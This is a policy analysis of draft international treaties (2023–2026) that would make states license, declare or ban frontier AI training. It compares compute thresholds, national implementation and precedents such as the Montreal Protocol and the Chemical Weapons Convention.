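# Draft AI treaties that would oblige states to license, declare and ban frontier AI development, 2023 to 2026

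## How a treaty between states can bind AI developers

Draft AI treaties are proposed agreements between governments on how far developers may develop the most capable artificial intelligence, and under what controls. Researchers and campaign groups have published several since 2023. Most of them fear that people will lose control of artificial superintelligence (ASI), a loose term for AI that far exceeds human ability at most or all tasks. No government has adopted any of these drafts. They are worth reading closely because they specify which training runs a state must forbid, which it must report and to whom, and what happens to a company that goes ahead anyway.

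A treaty is a written agreement between states. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) notes that a treaty in force governs the conduct of the states that have voluntarily joined it, which are called state parties. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic cannot become state parties, and in many legal systems they cannot be prosecuted under a treaty clause alone. Each state party therefore has to pass laws and empower agencies to make the people and companies under its authority follow the treaty's rules. This step is called national implementation, and every rule for developers in the drafts depends on it. In those legal systems, if a state joins the treaty but never legislates, it breaks its promise to other states, but a laboratory that continues training breaks no law.

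### Three duties that already exist in other treaties

The draft AI treaties would require states to license developers, declare their activities, and ban some of those activities, with penalties for violations. International law has precedents for all three obligations.

A licence is permission that a developer must hold before starting an activity, and that an authority can refuse, make conditional or withdraw. The *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997) added a licensing duty to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under Article 4B, governments must "establish and implement a system for licensing" imports and exports of controlled substances, whether new, used, recycled or reclaimed. The article leaves the licences to governments and gives no criteria for refusing one. It does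 add an outside check, because a party must report on its system to the protocol's Secretariat within three months of introducing it. The Secretariat circulates a list of the parties that have reported and passes it to an Implementation Committee, which can recommend action. Developing countries could delay licensing until 2002 for one group of chemicals and until 2005 for another.

Nearly every party reports complying with Article 4B, the Montreal Protocol's licensing requirement. The parties later extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, the refrigerants brought under control by the Kigali Amendment. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/10*, 162 of the amendment's 169 parties have reported working licensing systems for these gases, as have four countries that have not ratified it. Djibouti and San Marino are late and have until 31 March 2026 to report, and San Marino is invited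 to explain itself to the committee. The parties also credit licensing with much of the phase-out's success, though they are judging their own work, and the count shows only that the systems exist, not that they stop smuggling. Still, it is good evidence that a treaty can get well over a hundred governments to set up the same kind of licensing system.

Article 4B of the Montreal Protocol is a limited precedent for AI. It requires licences to import and export the controlled chemicals, which already pass through customs, but not to make them. An AI treaty that licensed training would regulate an activity that may take place entirely inside one company's buildings.

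A declaration is a report that a state must make to other states or to an international body. The model here is the Chemical Weapons Convention, published by its oversight body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Many toxic chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, so Article VI lets states keep making them for peaceful purposes but requires governments to report on the industry. Each state party must make "an initial declaration on relevant chemicals and facilities" within 30 days of the convention taking effect for it, and "annual declarations" after that.

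Inspectors check the declarations that states make under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the level of scrutiny depends on the schedule in which a chemical is listed. Schedule 1 chemicals are subject to systematic on-site inspection and permanent monitoring instruments, while Schedules 2 and 3 are subject to data monitoring and on-site verification. Under Article VI, the inspectorate must also avoid undue intrusion into peaceful chemical activity and follow an annex on confidential information. AI developers would want the same protection, since a declaration about a training run could reveal a good deal about a firm's methods. To make its declarations, a government also needs a further national law that compels its companies to report to it.

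The last duty is to prohibit and punish, which Article VII of the same convention sets out explicitly. Each state party must forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids states to do, and this duty includes "enacting penal legislation with respect to such activity". It must extend those penal laws to its own nationals wherever they are, and it must not permit the forbidden activity in any place under its control. The counterpart in an AI treaty is a prohibited-development offence, a national law that punishes people or companies for forbidden AI development. The clause on nationals abroad would matter especially in an AI treaty, because researchers can move to a more permissive country more easily than a chemical plant can.

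The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to enact "penal" legislation. A legal commentary from the OPCW explains that this may involve either criminal or administrative sanctions, so a state need not threaten anyone with prison. The commentary also reproduces model wording for national laws, which restates the convention's central promise by states, nearly word for word, as a prohibition that begins "No person shall".

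Australia's implementing Act, in the compilation published by the Australian Government (2014), combines all three duties. It is an offence to produce a scheduled chemical except in accordance with a permit, or to breach a permit's conditions. To protect the flow of information, the Act also makes it an offence to make false or misleading statements or to interfere with monitoring equipment. It provides for a register of permits and notifications, a director to run the national office, and rules for international inspections. Article VI required Australia only to "adopt the necessary measures" to keep toxic chemicals in peaceful use, and Australia chose to do so through permits. The draft AI treaties differ on whether to leave this choice to their parties or prescribe licences outright.

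### Why drafters count calculations

An AI treaty cannot list dangerous models before they exist, as chemical negotiators could list molecules, so it needs a measurable trigger by which a company and its government can know that a duty applies. Most drafters have chosen training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

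Its great advantage is timing. A developer can work out the training compute of a run before starting it, by multiplying four things: the number of chips, the calculations each chip can perform per second, the share of that speed the run will achieve in practice, and the running time in seconds. Take 10,000 NVIDIA H100s, a widely used AI chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. (Drafters often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents for this reason.) If the run achieves 40 per cent of the chips' top speed for 90 days, the sum is

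10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An inspector who knows how many chips a data centre has, and how long they ran, can roughly make the same estimate. Capabilities are harder to estimate. Developers can generally expect a larger run to give a better model, but they have to test the model to learn whether it can, for example, find and exploit software flaws unaided. By then the model exists, and someone can copy or steal it. A licence that depended on capabilities alone would therefore come too late for a treaty meant to stop certain models from being made.

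Legislators already use compute thresholds, though for milder purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known ones. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and places extra obligations on its provider. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither law forbids training above its threshold. The run in the example would exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 90 days would take about 32,000 of the same chips.

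The draft treaties are stricter. Several ban training above a set amount of compute, and in a range below that limit they let developers train only under regulation, reporting or approval.

The objection to compute thresholds is that the amount of computation used to train a model is only an indirect measure of how dangerous it is. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of computation, so a fixed ceiling becomes looser every year unless someone lowers it. Developers also add capabilities in post-training, the further training that follows a model's first large run, and a careless definition might not count it. The European law reduces the problem by treating its threshold as a presumption and also considering other indicators and benchmarks. A ban can't be as flexible, since a company needs to know beforehand whether it is about to commit an offence. On balance,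 compute looks like a sound trigger for a duty to report or apply for permission, where an error means some extra paperwork, but a weaker basis for deciding what is safe. The drafts that rely most on a ceiling therefore need a procedure for revising it.

### Articles, designs and frameworks

Some published proposals are full sets of treaty articles that a diplomat could in principle present for negotiation now. The most complete is the 2025 draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research nonprofit. Others, such as the plan published by the campaign group ControlAI, are detailed designs that explain which body would do what and what a state would have to enact, but leave the legal wording to negotiators. A design is easier to read than a treaty text but harder to pin down, because gaps in the wording don't show until someone tries to write it.

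Villalobos and Maas define a framework convention as a treaty that starts a two-step process, in which states first accept broad obligations and later make them specific in agreements called protocols. The first treaty states objectives, commits parties to general duties such as taking "measures", and creates a conference of the parties and a secretariat to keep negotiations going, as the United Nations climate convention did. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed one for AI in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024). As Villalobos and Maas summarise it, the proposal has three aims: to realise and share AI's benefits, to reduce severe global risks, and to ensure legitimate and effective decisions about AI's future. States can sign a framework convention while they still disagree, but the specific duties take time to follow. In the ozone regime, the framework convention dates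 from 1985, the Montreal Protocol from 1987, and the licensing article from 1997. Villalobos and Maas accept that many framework conventions have been ineffective, and they favour a hybrid with a wide scope but firm obligations from the start wherever states already agree. They cite the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which laid down detailed rules for moving waste and left liability to a later protocol. A hybrid is difficult for frontier AI because states do not yet agree on licensing and bans.

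### Where governments stand in December 2026

One binding international treaty on AI exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that sixteen countries have signed, and that as of July 2025 none of them came from the Global Majority, broadly the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The convention contains no duty to license frontier training. Villalobos and Maas observe that it pays less attention to the risks of more advanced models, and they list exceptions for private actors, national security, national defence and activities before deployment. Because training happens before deployment,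 a training licence would fall under the last exception.

National law offers little to build on either. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own, among them Britain, Japan, Brazil and the European Union. Only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and outside the European Union none of the twenty required developers to have their models evaluated. Prohibitions targeted uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. The paper notes that these governments face companies they "cannot license or tax", since most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China. A licensing treaty that included neither country would therefore cover few of those developers.

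China and Russia have both recently backed something close to the opposite of these draft treaties. In September 2026 every member of the G20, the group of major economies, endorsed an American framework for light-touch AI regulation, and The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) counted China and Russia among its supporters. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) describes the common ground as caution about building new regulatory systems for AI and a preference for existing regulators, with large differences over safety still open. Most of the draft treaties would need a new regulator in every participating country and a new international body above them.

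On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and they should be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should have confidence that AI is a force for good, kept out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The reporting and checking guardrails loosely resemble declaration and verification, the inspections and monitoring by which treaty parties check one another.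 But the reports would come from companies, not from states answering to other states, and none of the guardrails requires a licence or creates an offence.

Britain will also seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This is the usual order for a treaty, but it means Britain is asking other states for rules it has not yet enacted itself. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says Britain has a chance to lead but needs the United States and China on board. An earlier paper from the same institute, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), is more pessimistic and suggests that rapid progress may not be politically possible without a crisis.

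### The drafts

The main drafts and designs that give content to the three duties are these:

- **2023:** the *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation*, which sets a ceiling on training compute
- **2023:** Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's treaty for a global compute cap
- **2023:** *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Robert Trager and colleagues, a design for certifying national licensing systems
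- **2024:** ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, which combines national licences with an international treaty
- **2025:** the Conditional AI Safety Treaty put forward by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, which lets frontier training continue under audit
- **2025:** MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which restricts both training runs and some kinds of AI research

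## Two 2023 treaties built on a ceiling for training compute

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published their Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence in November 2023 and revised the paper in September 2025. The 2023 version has fourteen articles, some of which resemble those of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The preamble refers to the need to "make every effort to avert the danger of such a catastrophe", which is the NPT's phrase about nuclear war with one word changed. Article IX commits the parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending an AI arms race, in words very close to the NPT's promise about the nuclear one. The borrowed wording has a weakness, because it is hard to prove that a government has failed to negotiate sincerely, and non-nuclear states have complained for decades that the nuclear powers have not kept the NPT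 promise. When the AI draft went online for comment, one reader asked what the clause would entail.

The rest of the treaty has less precedent because it limits the number of calculations used to train a model, which no arms control agreement has tried to do.

### The ceiling and the band below it

Article II contains the central promise, in which each state party undertakes to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of military and civilian AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", which starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. States must regulate, but need not ban, systems between a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP and that ceiling.

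These numbers are low. The ceiling is a tenth of the level at which the European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on a developer, and a hundredth of the level in California's law. On the earlier assumptions for an H100 chip, about 320 chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, and 10,000 chips reach it in under three days. A single H100 passes the Danger Threshold in about a month. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP and would have fallen in the regulated band. GPT-4, released eight months before the treaty, was almost certainly over the ceiling.

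The ban extends to possession and use, and no clause exempts models that already exist. A government that ratified the treaty would therefore have had to order companies to withdraw products that its citizens were using every day. The preamble justifies these strict terms by comparing the risks of AI with those of nuclear war and uncontrolled pandemics. It states that nobody should create human-level AI until the international community is confident it can control it.

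In *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper that sets out the policy behind the treaty, Miotti and Wasil argue that governments can monitor advanced AI development because it needs extremely large quantities of hardware, and only a few major data centres are powerful enough. This was a fair description of the most advanced work in 2023, but it does not fit a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a few hundred modern chips can reach in a few months. To enforce that ceiling, a government would have to watch universities, start-ups and ordinary cloud customers as well as the leading laboratories. The low ceiling gives the treaty its margin of safety but also makes it much more expensive to police.

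Article I defines a FLOP as a single-precision operation, meaning one on 32-bit numbers. Developers do most of the arithmetic in large training runs at 16 bits or fewer, because chips do it many times faster that way, and the usual performance figure for an H100 chip assumes 16 bits. Read literally, the definition means that most of the computation in a modern run would not count. A conversion rule would solve this, but the draft has none.

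The treaty also leaves unclear which stages of the work count. Article II sets its thresholds by the compute "required to develop" a system, which is probably broad enough to include post-training, but the treaty does not define "development". Researchers disagree about whether a compute threshold should count only the first training run or also later enhancement and even the compute used to operate the finished model (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025).

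Article II also requires states to prohibit the development and use of human-level AI, artificial general intelligence, ASI and "other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence systems", whatever their training compute. This covers dangerous models that a clever method might produce below 10²⁴ FLOP. But the definitions are loose. Artificial general intelligence means human-level performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", without confinement to a narrow domain, and ASI exceeds human-level performance "in most or all domains". Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether chatbots on sale in 2026 meet the definition of general intelligence, and a developer could not be sure before training whether a model would count as human-level. The treaty defines "dangerous" systems but not "highly dangerous" ones, the phrase used in the ban.

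### Whether "must show" creates a licence

Any entity developing or using a system in the regulated band "must show that they are following appropriate regulations and safeguards". The examples in Article II are information security, probabilistic risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities, third-party audits and rules protecting fundamental rights.

Like a licensing system, this clause puts the burden of proof on the developer. But it does not require the developer to show anything before training starts. It names no authority to receive the evidence, and gives nobody the power to refuse permission, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. A state party could satisfy Article II with a full licensing law, under which no one trains above 10²¹ FLOP without a permit, or with a law asking companies to file an auditor's certificate once a year, after the models exist. Under either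 law, developers "must show" their safeguards. Article 4B of the Montreal Protocol also leaves governments free to choose their licensing criteria, but it obliges them to have a licensing system.

So the treaty requires regulation that puts the burden of proof on the developer, and it permits licensing but doesn't require it. Miotti and Wasil probably had something closer to a licence in mind. According to Scholefield and colleagues, they argue in the companion paper that developers should provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies do in other high-risk industries, and ideally prove that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions. They accept that nobody can prove this in practice and suggest that broader risk assessments could be used instead.

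The treaty's wording is more modest than that ambition. A company must show through documents and inspections that it follows safeguards, but it need not show that its model is safe, so a careful company with a dangerous model would pass. This may be the only requirement that regulators could apply, since the British government's AI Security Institute, in a passage quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, has acknowledged that testing cannot yet provide confident assurance that a particular system is safe.

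The words "or using" extend the duty to every entity that uses a system above 10²¹ FLOP. In theory, a hospital or school running a chatbot of GPT-3's size would have to show its own safeguards. Miotti and Wasil may have meant only companies that offer models to the public, but the clause is not limited to them. Each legislature would need to write in an exception, and the exceptions would differ.

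### Declaring chips, and leaving out training runs

Under the declaration duty in Article V, each state party must report the size and location of "large concentrations" of advanced hardware to "relevant international authorities". No article expressly requires a state to report that a company in its territory is about to start a training run, or how large the run will be. Under Article VIII, states agree to report evidence of dangerous development and insights about dangerous capabilities, and under Article IV they agree to share what they learn from monitoring AI in good faith. But neither clause sets a schedule or specifies what a report must contain.

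A treaty could reasonably require states to declare chips instead of training runs, because inspectors can count chips, and a list of data centres reveals less about a company's methods than a description of its training would. Inspectors could also use a hardware declaration to calculate the most compute a site could have used. A site with 10,000 H100s, for example, could complete a run thirty times the ceiling every 90 days.

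Other states could not tell from the declaration whether the site was training a model above the ceiling. The same chips might be answering customers' questions, or running a thousand small experiments that each stay below the Danger Threshold. Article V also requires the reporting procedure to allow "comprehensive verification" that declared hardware is not producing models above the ceiling, and to make it possible to detect secret facilities. But it leaves the means to a later protocol on investigations by independent evaluators, which the parties promise only to negotiate. Until that protocol exists, other states would know where the chips are but have to trust the host government about their use. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal that would help, under which cloud companies report how much compute each customer uses.

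Article V also relies on the phrase "large concentrations", which the draft does not define, as an online commenter pointed out. The definition of "advanced hardware" does not narrow the duty to declare, because it covers any chip that can be used to build systems above the Danger Threshold, and one H100 can do that in a month. The duty therefore depends on how many chips count as a large concentration. To catch a 90-day run at the ceiling, the cutoff could be no higher than about 320 H100s, and it would have to be lower to catch a company that spread its run over several buildings. A cutoff of 10,000 would be much easier to administer but would miss most of what the treaty bans.

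The other phrase, "relevant international authorities", refers to bodies that do not exist. Under Article VI the parties must negotiate the creation of an international agency to verify compliance, so the first declarations would have no obvious recipient when the treaty took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, created its own inspectorate in the same text that required states to declare their facilities.

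Article II also requires states to monitor AI development, investigate credible threats, and notify the United Nations Security Council whenever they suspect an individual or group of developing a highly dangerous system. Sending these reports to the Council shows how seriously the drafters took the threat, since it is the only UN body that can order sanctions or force. But the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, are permanent members, and either could veto action over a laboratory on its own soil.

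### A ban without a penalty

Every prohibition in Article II takes the form "each State Party undertakes to prohibit", so it binds companies only through national law, and the treaty specifies almost nothing about what that law must contain. Article V calls for "appropriate measures" of enforcement and the infrastructure to support them. Under Article XI, each party accepts responsibility for regulating developers under its jurisdiction whose activities could threaten national or global security. Neither Article V nor Article XI requires states to create a criminal offence or any other penalty.

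The Chemical Weapons Convention is much more exact, and it requires parties to extend their penal laws to their nationals abroad. Under Miotti and Wasil's text, a party could punish illegal training with prison or with a fine that a large company would treat as a cost of business, and other parties would have little ground for complaint. A party also would not have to prosecute its own citizens who moved to a non-member state and trained a forbidden model there. Because a few hundred rented chips can reach the ceiling, developers could easily evade the ban by moving to such a state.

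One can defend the omission because legal systems differ in whether they can prosecute companies, and a treaty that dictates penalties is harder to ratify. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this by requiring states to pass penal legislation without fixing sentences, and Miotti and Wasil could have copied that clause as they copied others. As drafted, their treaty prohibits development without requiring states to make it a crime, so how much it deters would depend on the national laws that follow.

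If states disagree about whether one of them has kept its promise, Article XII directs them to settle the dispute through consultation, negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. It does not provide for sanctions or a court with compulsory jurisdiction. A party can withdraw on six months' notice.

### Who may change the thresholds

Article III states that algorithmic progress will make a fixed ceiling less restrictive, and it calls the thresholds "imperfect proxies". It therefore provides for a conference of the parties in Geneva, one year after the treaty takes effect and at least once a year after that, to review the Moratorium Threshold. Article X also provides for a conference in Geneva at the same interval, presumably the same meeting, to discuss changes to both thresholds and other matters.

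Under Article VI, the future international agency "would be responsible for adjusting" both thresholds. It may lift the Moratorium Threshold altogether if it acquires compelling evidence that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and ASI.

The treaty does not rank the two bodies, so their overlapping powers could conflict. Suppose the agency's scientists conclude that the ceiling should fall to 10²³ FLOP and a majority of governments at the Geneva conference object. The agency may adjust the ceiling and the conference may review it, but no provision determines whether a review can overturn an adjustment. Until the agency exists, the conference may review and discuss, but no article sets a voting rule or authorises it to decide. The treaty also has no amendment clause, so the parties would have to fall back on the general law of treaties, under which an amendment binds only the states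 that accept it. Some parties could then have a ceiling of 10²³ FLOP and others 10²⁴.

*Taking control* has signatories meet at least once a year to discuss how the treaty is working, share information about risks and consider changes to the threshold. Miotti and Wasil seem to have pictured this meeting as the main way to revise the threshold, but once a year is probably not often enough. Scholefield and colleagues cite two researchers, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. Scholefield and colleagues also note that the European Union's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a Californian bill vetoed in 2024 all let an official body revise the threshold without reconvening the legislators. Article VI follows that model, but only after the parties have agreed to create the agency, and it obliges them only to negotiate.

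A company needs to know which body sets the threshold. If national law makes it an offence to train above "the threshold in force", the company must be able to look that number up, and two bodies with overlapping powers might set different ones.

### Emergency plans and whistleblowers

Article IV requires each state party to develop and test at least one emergency response plan. The state must be able to detect and halt dangerous development quickly, for instance by stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses the ceiling. It must also be able to stop a dangerous model from spreading, for instance by withdrawing access to the application programming interface through which outside software uses the model on the developer's servers. *Taking control* recommends that national security and intelligence experts help build this capacity, since they have experience with emergency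 plans.

The clause is one of the more practical in the treaty, and a government could adopt it without waiting for others. But to stop a run as it crosses 10²⁴ FLOP, an official must know that the run is happening and roughly how far it has got, and a cluster of 10,000 H100s can reach that threshold in less than three days. The hardware declarations in Article V don't include this information, so states would have to collect it under their own laws, most simply by requiring developers to give notice of large runs. Withdrawing access also works only while the developer keeps the model on its own machines. Once someone has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can run a copy.

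Companies could supply some of the missing information. Under Article VIII, the parties set up a hotline between national leaders for AI emergencies and a similar channel for civilian developers. States must require these developers to share evidence of dangerous development, insights about dangerous capabilities and suspected breaches of the treaty. This is the treaty's clearest reporting duty on companies, and it covers what developers learn about their rivals as well as about their own models. But it applies only when a developer has found something alarming, so it does not replace routine notice of a training run.

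Article VIII also obliges states to protect whistleblowers, without specifying the protections. Article I defines a whistleblower as someone who reports unlawful or dangerous development to the state where it is taking place or to a trusted international agency. An engineer who tells a foreign government or a newspaper is not covered. If the dangerous project belongs to the state itself, an engineer's only protected route is an international agency that the treaty has yet to create.

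### Two ratifications

The treaty takes effect 60 days after the second state ratifies it. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications, and the NPT needed those of its three depositary governments and forty other states. Miotti and Wasil's low threshold fits the sequence they propose in *Taking control*. Countries leading in AI development, by which they meant the United States and Britain, would first cap training compute at home. The first country to do so would then draft a treaty for others to join, and members would have to demonstrate their compliance to an international organisation.

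Two willing governments could bring the treaty into force quickly, without waiting for a slow diplomatic conference, but the ceiling would bind only them until others joined. If the United States and Britain ratified and China did not, American companies would be limited to far smaller models than their Chinese competitors could train. If the first two parties had no frontier developers, the treaty would be in force but change almost nothing. Scholefield and colleagues conclude that their own proposed treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective. Their reasoning applies more strongly to an outright ban, since a state complying alone would give up more.

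Article VII offers governments a little in return for that burden. The parties promise to collaborate so that the benefits of safe AI reach the whole world. The commenter who queried "large concentrations" suspected that this promise would put some countries off. Scholefield and colleagues, by contrast, consider benefit-sharing in general and trade the two most promising incentives for joining an agreement. Both could be right about different countries, because the states that lead in AI would have to contribute the most, and the treaty most needs their signatures.

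### TAISC: an international laboratory under a second ceiling

The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), which Tolga Bilge proposed in 2023, is also built on a ceiling for training compute but structures it differently. Miotti and Wasil listed it in their references as a treaty blueprint. Miotti and Bilge later worked together on *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan for national licences and an international treaty.

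As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, TAISC has two thresholds. Above 10²³ FLOP, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, an international institution, may develop models. Above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, not even the laboratory may. The laboratory would also research AI safety and what Bilge calls "the alignment problem", how to make an AI system pursue the aims its designers intend. The treaty would also create a second body, the International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission.

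| Draft | Threshold | What happens above it | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ FLOP | Regulation; developers must show safeguards | Fewer than one |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | About 320 |
| TAISC | 10²³ FLOP | Only the joint laboratory may develop | About 32 |
| TAISC | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban, including for the laboratory | About 8,000 |

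TAISC is the stricter of the two treaties for companies. Its limit on private training is a tenth of Miotti and Wasil's ceiling, too low to train even a model of GPT-3's size. Scholefield and colleagues give 10²³ FLOP both as the point where TAISC's regulation begins and as the point where the laboratory takes over. There therefore appears to be no range in which a company could train under supervision, and a national authority would have nothing to license.

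The review by Scholefield and colleagues covers TAISC's thresholds and institutions but not the laws that its parties must pass. However, the laboratory's monopoly implies that each state party would at least have to stop everyone else in its territory from training above 10²³ FLOP. That would take national legislation of the kind Article II of Miotti and Wasil's treaty calls for. The duty would apply even to very small operations, since about 32 H100s can reach that figure in 90 days.

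TAISC provides for a commission, while Article VI of Miotti and Wasil's draft only commits the parties to negotiate an international body. Scholefield and colleagues group both drafts as treaties that establish such a body, which seems right only for TAISC.

### Whether an international laboratory should be exempt

Miotti and Wasil also have an international laboratory in mind, though their treaty does not name it. In *Taking control* they describe a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would enforce the global compute cap. Scholefield and colleagues report that MAGIC would also develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP, which the treaty forbids everyone else to develop.

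The treaty itself contains no such exemption, although it gives the future agency the task of researching highly powerful systems, with the ultimate aim of learning to control them. If the agency opened a laboratory in a country that was party to the treaty, Article II would oblige that country to prohibit work there above the ceiling. Yet the agency can lift the ceiling only once it has compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI and ASI safely, and it is difficult to see how it could gather that evidence without exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP itself.

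A reader who noticed the missing exemption online was glad it was missing and argued that adding one would be a very bad idea. The compute cap assumes that nobody knows how to build artificial general intelligence safely, so the reader reasoned that a system would escape control whether OpenAI, the American military or an international body built it. If the ceiling is low enough that exceeding it is certainly safe, the reader argued, governments will want to exceed it for critical projects of their own. If it is high enough that nobody can be sure, the consortium can't safely exceed it either. The reader also thought that people can accept a rule with no exceptions because everyone would otherwise die, but will not accept being told that the danger is real and a more responsible group will handle it.

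Article VI gives part of an answer, since a moratorium that can end only on evidence needs somebody to collect it. The preamble gives another part, because it counts human misuse as a danger alongside uncontrolled systems, while the reader's argument deals only with loss of control. A single laboratory would leave criminals and hostile governments with fewer places to steal a model from, and with no competitor close behind, it could stop when a test went badly. Scholefield and colleagues, citing a paper by Wasil and others, add that a joint research project may attract technical experts to the institutions that oversee an agreement, which would otherwise struggle to hire them.

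None of this answers the objection directly. The reader's reasoning about loss of control holds against an exemption with no upper limit, like the one for MAGIC, because an international staff has no special knowledge of how to keep such a system under control. TAISC is less exposed to it because its joint laboratory has a ceiling of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But that is close to outside estimates of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, and companies have since gone far beyond it without the catastrophe the drafters feared. In hindsight, work in the laboratory's reserved range was fairly safe, so the other half of the dilemma applies, and governments would ask why they should not do the work themselves.

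Scholefield and colleagues also decline to exempt an international research institute, and they acknowledge that this departs from TAISC, the consortium plan and the framework convention of Cass-Beggs and colleagues. They give up less by this than Miotti and Wasil would, because their treaty lets any developer train above the threshold until public auditors judge the risk unacceptable, so nobody needs a special laboratory to do so.

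## International certification of national AI licensing

Miotti and Wasil's treaty obliges states to regulate AI below its ceiling but contains no test of whether they regulate well. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) centers on such a test. Under its proposal for jurisdictional certification, an International AI Organization (IAIO) would check whether a state's regulation of AI developers meets agreed standards, and would certify the state rather than companies or models.

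The paper contains no treaty articles, and Trager and colleagues think the IAIO could work without powers granted by treaty because states would conform out of national interest. The slides *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) list the absence of a treaty among the design's advantages. A few willing governments could start quickly, but they could also leave quickly, since a state that repealed its licensing law would lose its certificate without breaking a treaty.

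### From standards to certificates

The IAIO would write the standards with national regulators, in consultation with companies and academics. The standards would be minimums covering risks that all states share, especially threats to public safety, so the European Union and the United States could still take different approaches to privacy.

Each state would then supervise developers under its own law. Trager and colleagues leave the exact mechanism to governments but sketch one version with three licences.

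| What needs a licence | Suggested trigger | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and deploying a frontier model | More than 10²⁴ FLOP | The company files details of its data, training procedure and hardware in advance; the company or a third party evaluates the risks |
| A company that trains large models | A compute level left open | The company shows that its systems are secure and that it has followed earlier rules |
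| A data centre and its operator | More than 1,000 data-centre chips | The operator accounts for its chips, turns away unlicensed customers and projects, and reports frontier training |

The 10²⁴ figure matches Miotti and Wasil's ceiling, but here it is only the threshold at which a developer needs permission. The design has no ceiling, though a footnote suggests that a strict cap could help manage the risk.

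Under the two suggested numbers, a company could train a frontier model at a site too small to need a licence, because on the earlier assumptions 1,000 H100s pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. The company would still break the law if it had no licence for the model, but the site's operator would have no duty to report it. Trager and colleagues offer both numbers only as examples and suggest that a site's total computing speed might be a better measure than its number of chips.

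The IAIO would audit a state by checking whether it had written the standards into law and whether its regulator could reliably enforce them. A small country could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly, but its own authorities would impose any penalties. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, gives overly lax rules and a failure to enforce them as examples of how a state could fail. Participating states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state, and could also stop selling specialised chips to that state.

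States would have to give the IAIO information about their regulation, but they would not have to declare training runs. The IAIO might also track who owns AI chips and where the chips are, though Trager and colleagues treat this as optional. They want national penalties for irresponsible development but name no kind of AI that every state must prohibit.

### Aviation, shipping and finance

The closest model for the IAIO is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that audits how well governments oversee aviation and publishes the results. ICAO does not ground aircraft itself, but the American aviation regulator assesses other countries against ICAO's standards and can bar the airlines of a country whose oversight falls short. Trager and colleagues argue this shows that an international body can audit while states enforce.

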